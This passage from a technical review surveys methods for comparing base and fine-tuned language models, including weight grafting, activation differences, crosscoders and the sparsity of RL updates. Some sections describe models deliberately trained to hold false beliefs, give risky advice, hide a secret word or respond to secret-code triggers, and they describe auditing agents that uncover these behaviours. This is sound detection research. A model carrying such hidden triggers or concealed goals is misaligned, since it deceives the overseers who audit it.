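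The studies differ in other ways too. Wang and colleagues trained directly on the tasks they tested, while Goat-7B was trained on arithmetic and happened to get better at tracking boxes. Prakash and colleagues compared heads, which would hide much of the rewiring that comparing edges can reveal. Testing both kinds of task with one model and one search method would help separate these causes. For now, the inference works best as a soft preference, and only for tasks the base model already does well.

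### Copying new weights into the old model

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) use the weight change to study how a model recalls facts it learned during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models, with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters, on invented films starring real actors, then had the models complete prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with".

Their method runs the base model but can switch any component to its fine-tuned weights at any token position. For component c at position t, the weights are

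θ_c(t) = θ_c,base + γ_c(t) × (θ_c,tuned − θ_c,base)

where γ is 1 if the researcher wants the fine-tuned weights there and 0 otherwise. Activation patching overwrites whatever earlier components contributed to a value. Grafting leaves those contributions in place and changes only what the component does with them.

Nief and colleagues found two routes. In the first, enrichment, the model adds information about the film partner while processing the first actor's name. The causal mask blocks access to the rest of the prompt at that point, so what the model adds can't depend on the question. In the second, recall, the model retrieves the partner at the final position, just before it answers.

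Using the fine-tuned weights at both places almost fully restored the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them only everywhere else gave about the base model's performance, so the other positions couldn't retrieve the facts on their own. An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the five most likely next tokens.

Sometimes one route was enough. When enrichment alone worked, the base model's unchanged weights at the final position produced a fact that the base model had never learned. As in the example above, a frozen component gave a new output because its input had changed.

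The strength of the two routes varied between models. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. GPT-2 XL also did fairly well with fine-tuned weights everywhere except the final position, so the enrichment route's weakness in Gemma is not enough to rule it out in GPT-2 XL.

A language model that learns "A starred with B" generally can't infer "B starred with A". The researchers used this known limitation to find out which components recall the facts. They trained one model on the names in a single order, so that it learned the kind of sentence but not the reversed facts, and another on both orders. They then copied weights from the second model into the first at the final position. In Gemma and Llama, copying the MLPs and the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance. The rest of the attention mechanism seems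 to need training on the task but not on the particular fact.

A failed graft is harder to interpret than a successful one. Mixing two sets of weights sometimes made the models favour common words such as "the", so a graft may fail because of the mixing even if the selected weights are relevant. Each route alone also worked less well when the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, but combining them still worked well.

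### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject also changes how it processes other subjects, as Minder, Dumas and other researchers show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They studied 33 models that earlier work had deliberately given unusual properties, such as false beliefs about baking, a habit of giving risky financial advice, or a secret word to hide.

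Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five positions. They then converted these average differences into related words. At the most informative position, 20 to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the kind of training. Adding the difference to the activations while the model wrote also produced text resembling that data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a baking method.

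The researchers also gave this information to an AI agent, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent identified at least the general subject in 91% of cases after asking the models five questions. An agent without the activation differences did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The likely cause is overfitting. All the training texts share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. In LoRA's notation, A would read something present in almost every input, and B would always add the same thing. Removing the shared direction made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Two of three models got better at predicting ordinary text, and the result for the third was unclear.

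Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces, and one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts was enough to make a clear difference. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer reliably identified even the general subject. Some models, especially a small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, so weaker learning may explain part of the reduction.

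Fine-tuning on varied chat data left few or no such traces, so a method that works on narrowly trained models may fail on models with more ordinary training, where the signal is weaker and more spread out.

The same caution applies to *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), in which Goel, Kim and colleagues trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own weight change. They created 4,760 rank-1 updates, each of which makes a model bring up a particular topic when the prompt contains a secret code. They trained the adapter on all but 100 of these updates and tested it on those 100. Its descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. It did almost as well on a kind of trigger it had never seen. However, each update contained a single artificial behaviour. The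 adapter also gives only the topic, which a researcher could use as a hypothesis when searching for the circuit.

### Crosscoders and false new features

A crosscoder compares two models in more detail by describing their activations in terms of a shared dictionary. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each entry, or latent, ideally corresponds to one concept. In a crosscoder, an entry j has one strength fⱼ for a given text but a separate direction for each model:

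h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ,base and h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ,chat

These formulas omit constant terms. An entry whose base direction has zero length appears to be a concept that only the chat model has. Researchers had interpreted such entries as concepts introduced by fine-tuning.

In their study of crosscoders, Minder and colleagues identify two ways this inference can fail. Both come from the L1 penalty, which keeps the description sparse by adding to the training loss each entry's strength times the combined length of its two directions.

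They call the first problem complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the entry's strength is 1. For a direction of length d, the loss is

(size − d)² + 0.8d

The best length is the size minus 0.4, or zero if the result is negative. The chat direction therefore has length 0.6 and the base direction has length zero, even though the base model represents the concept.

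The second problem, latent decoupling, can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both models. At a strength of 1, one shared entry with two directions of length 1 adds 2 to the penalty. Two entries, one for each model, also add 1 + 1 = 2. Because the penalties are equal, the crosscoder may represent the same concept as two model-specific ones.

To detect these errors, the researchers measured how well each supposedly new direction explained the base model's activations relative to the chat model's. This ratio is expected to be zero for a new concept, but it would be 0.3 in the shrinkage example. They trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and most of the 3,176 entries that appeared to be unique to the chat model failed the test.

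BatchTopK instead enforces sparsity by keeping only the strongest entries across a batch of texts, without penalising length. Most of the entries that appeared unique to the chat model under this method passed, including entries for requests the model should refuse, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

The researchers tested whether these entries mattered by adding their contributions to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's later layers. For the first few tokens of a response, the more chat-specific half of the entries closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the other half closed 6%.

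Even with BatchTopK, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour over full responses as the dictionary did. An explanation based only on the dictionary would therefore leave out a lot. Minder and colleagues also say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during fine-tuning from an existing one that now activates on different texts. A circuit may therefore exist in the base model even if a crosscoder labels one of its features as new.

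### Looking for smaller changes

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. A narrow change affects few activations, so the crosscoder can reconstruct both models well while ignoring it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, modify the training to prevent this:

- They reserve 80% of the dictionary for entries that can differ between the models.
- They add a loss for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations, and allow only the reserved entries to contribute to this prediction.
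- They include responses written by each model to general prompts, since these are likely to show what fine-tuning changed.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with narrow fine-tuning. In each, it found at least one entry that influenced the trained behaviour. An earlier type of crosscoder with designated shared entries succeeded on six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. The misses are failures to detect a change, although Kassem and colleagues count them as false positives.

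A control using two identical copies of Llama found no entries specific to either model. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have no differences to find. Comparing two models that differ only by some harmless extra training would be more informative.

The test models are also of the same kinds as those in the study of readable traces, so it is still unclear whether the method works on models with broader training. Its advantage over other crosscoders is still useful evidence, because all of them were tested on the same models.

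When the fine-tuned model had been trained to give bad advice, increasing one of these entries made the original model give harmful answers too, so its later layers could already act on that direction. Kassem and colleagues interpret this as a capability that was present but normally inactive. However, pushing activations along a direction, like the swaps in causal abstraction, can produce an effect that the model never produces by itself.

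### Weight changes from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, 2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30% of the weights in ten models and left the rest effectively unchanged. This seems to narrow the search for circuits considerably.

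However, the changed weights were in nearly all the matrices, and most of the updates had almost full rank. A sparse matrix can still respond to every input direction. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix is 99.9% zeros, but it responds to all 1,000 input dimensions. The exclusions that hold for LoRA therefore don't apply to these updates.

Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that RL makes many tiny updates that disappear at limited numerical precision. In the common bfloat16 format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect. Weights that are exactly the same before and after training can still be ruled out as differences between the two models, but they may have received updates that rounding erased. The case for ruling out a weight is weaker if researchers count very small changes as zero, as *Sparsity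 Curse* (2026) does with a threshold.

An update can also have nearly full rank while a few directions account for most of its size. *GeoRA* (2026) reports this pattern for a full RL update and describes the update as highly compressible. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the largest direction alone, enlarging it to match the size of the whole update. Citing earlier work, they report that this preserves nearly all of the gain in reasoning.

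Other abilities mostly got worse. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a safety score fell from 77.4 with the full update to 73.2 with only the largest direction. Ye and colleagues conclude that the rest of the update maintains such abilities. But the model had scored 78.3 before RL, so the enlarged direction must have done some damage. The enlargement may have caused that damage, and the rest of the update may normally offset it. Either way, discarding the smaller directions would give a misleading picture of what RL did.

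RL and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, also change the weights in different ways. *ISO* (2026) compares how much each method changed the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix amplifies its main directions. In the models compared, RL changed the singular values 100 to 1,000 times less than supervised fine-tuning did, relative to the size of the weights. A rule about weight changes that is based on supervised fine-tuning may therefore not hold for RL.

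Knowing where RL changed one model doesn't reveal how it changed another. Mukherjee and colleagues found that runs with different data or algorithms changed many of the same weights, more than expected by chance. But in *Sparsity Curse*, the updates of different RL models pointed in unrelated directions. These findings are compatible because two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions.

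In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied activations instead of weights. They trained one sparse autoencoder on a small Qwen model's activations from before, during and after RL, so that each feature had the same meaning throughout. Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was largest in the late layers. The features that grew stronger mainly represented formatting, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas.

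*Sparsity Curse* reports that most RL weight updates are in the middle layers. The two findings are compatible, because changing weights in the middle layers can alter activations in every later layer. A researcher who saw only the late activations might look for the changed weights in the wrong layers.

When Du and colleagues strengthened the formatting entries in the original model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the model trained with RL. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so most of the early gain came from presenting answers properly. After a further 2,000 training steps, this accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that longer training also improved the reasoning.

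A further test used 29 problems that a related model solved only after RL. The version from before RL tried each problem 64 times and solved all 29 at least once. RL was therefore not needed to make these answers possible, but the two versions may still use different circuits to reach them.
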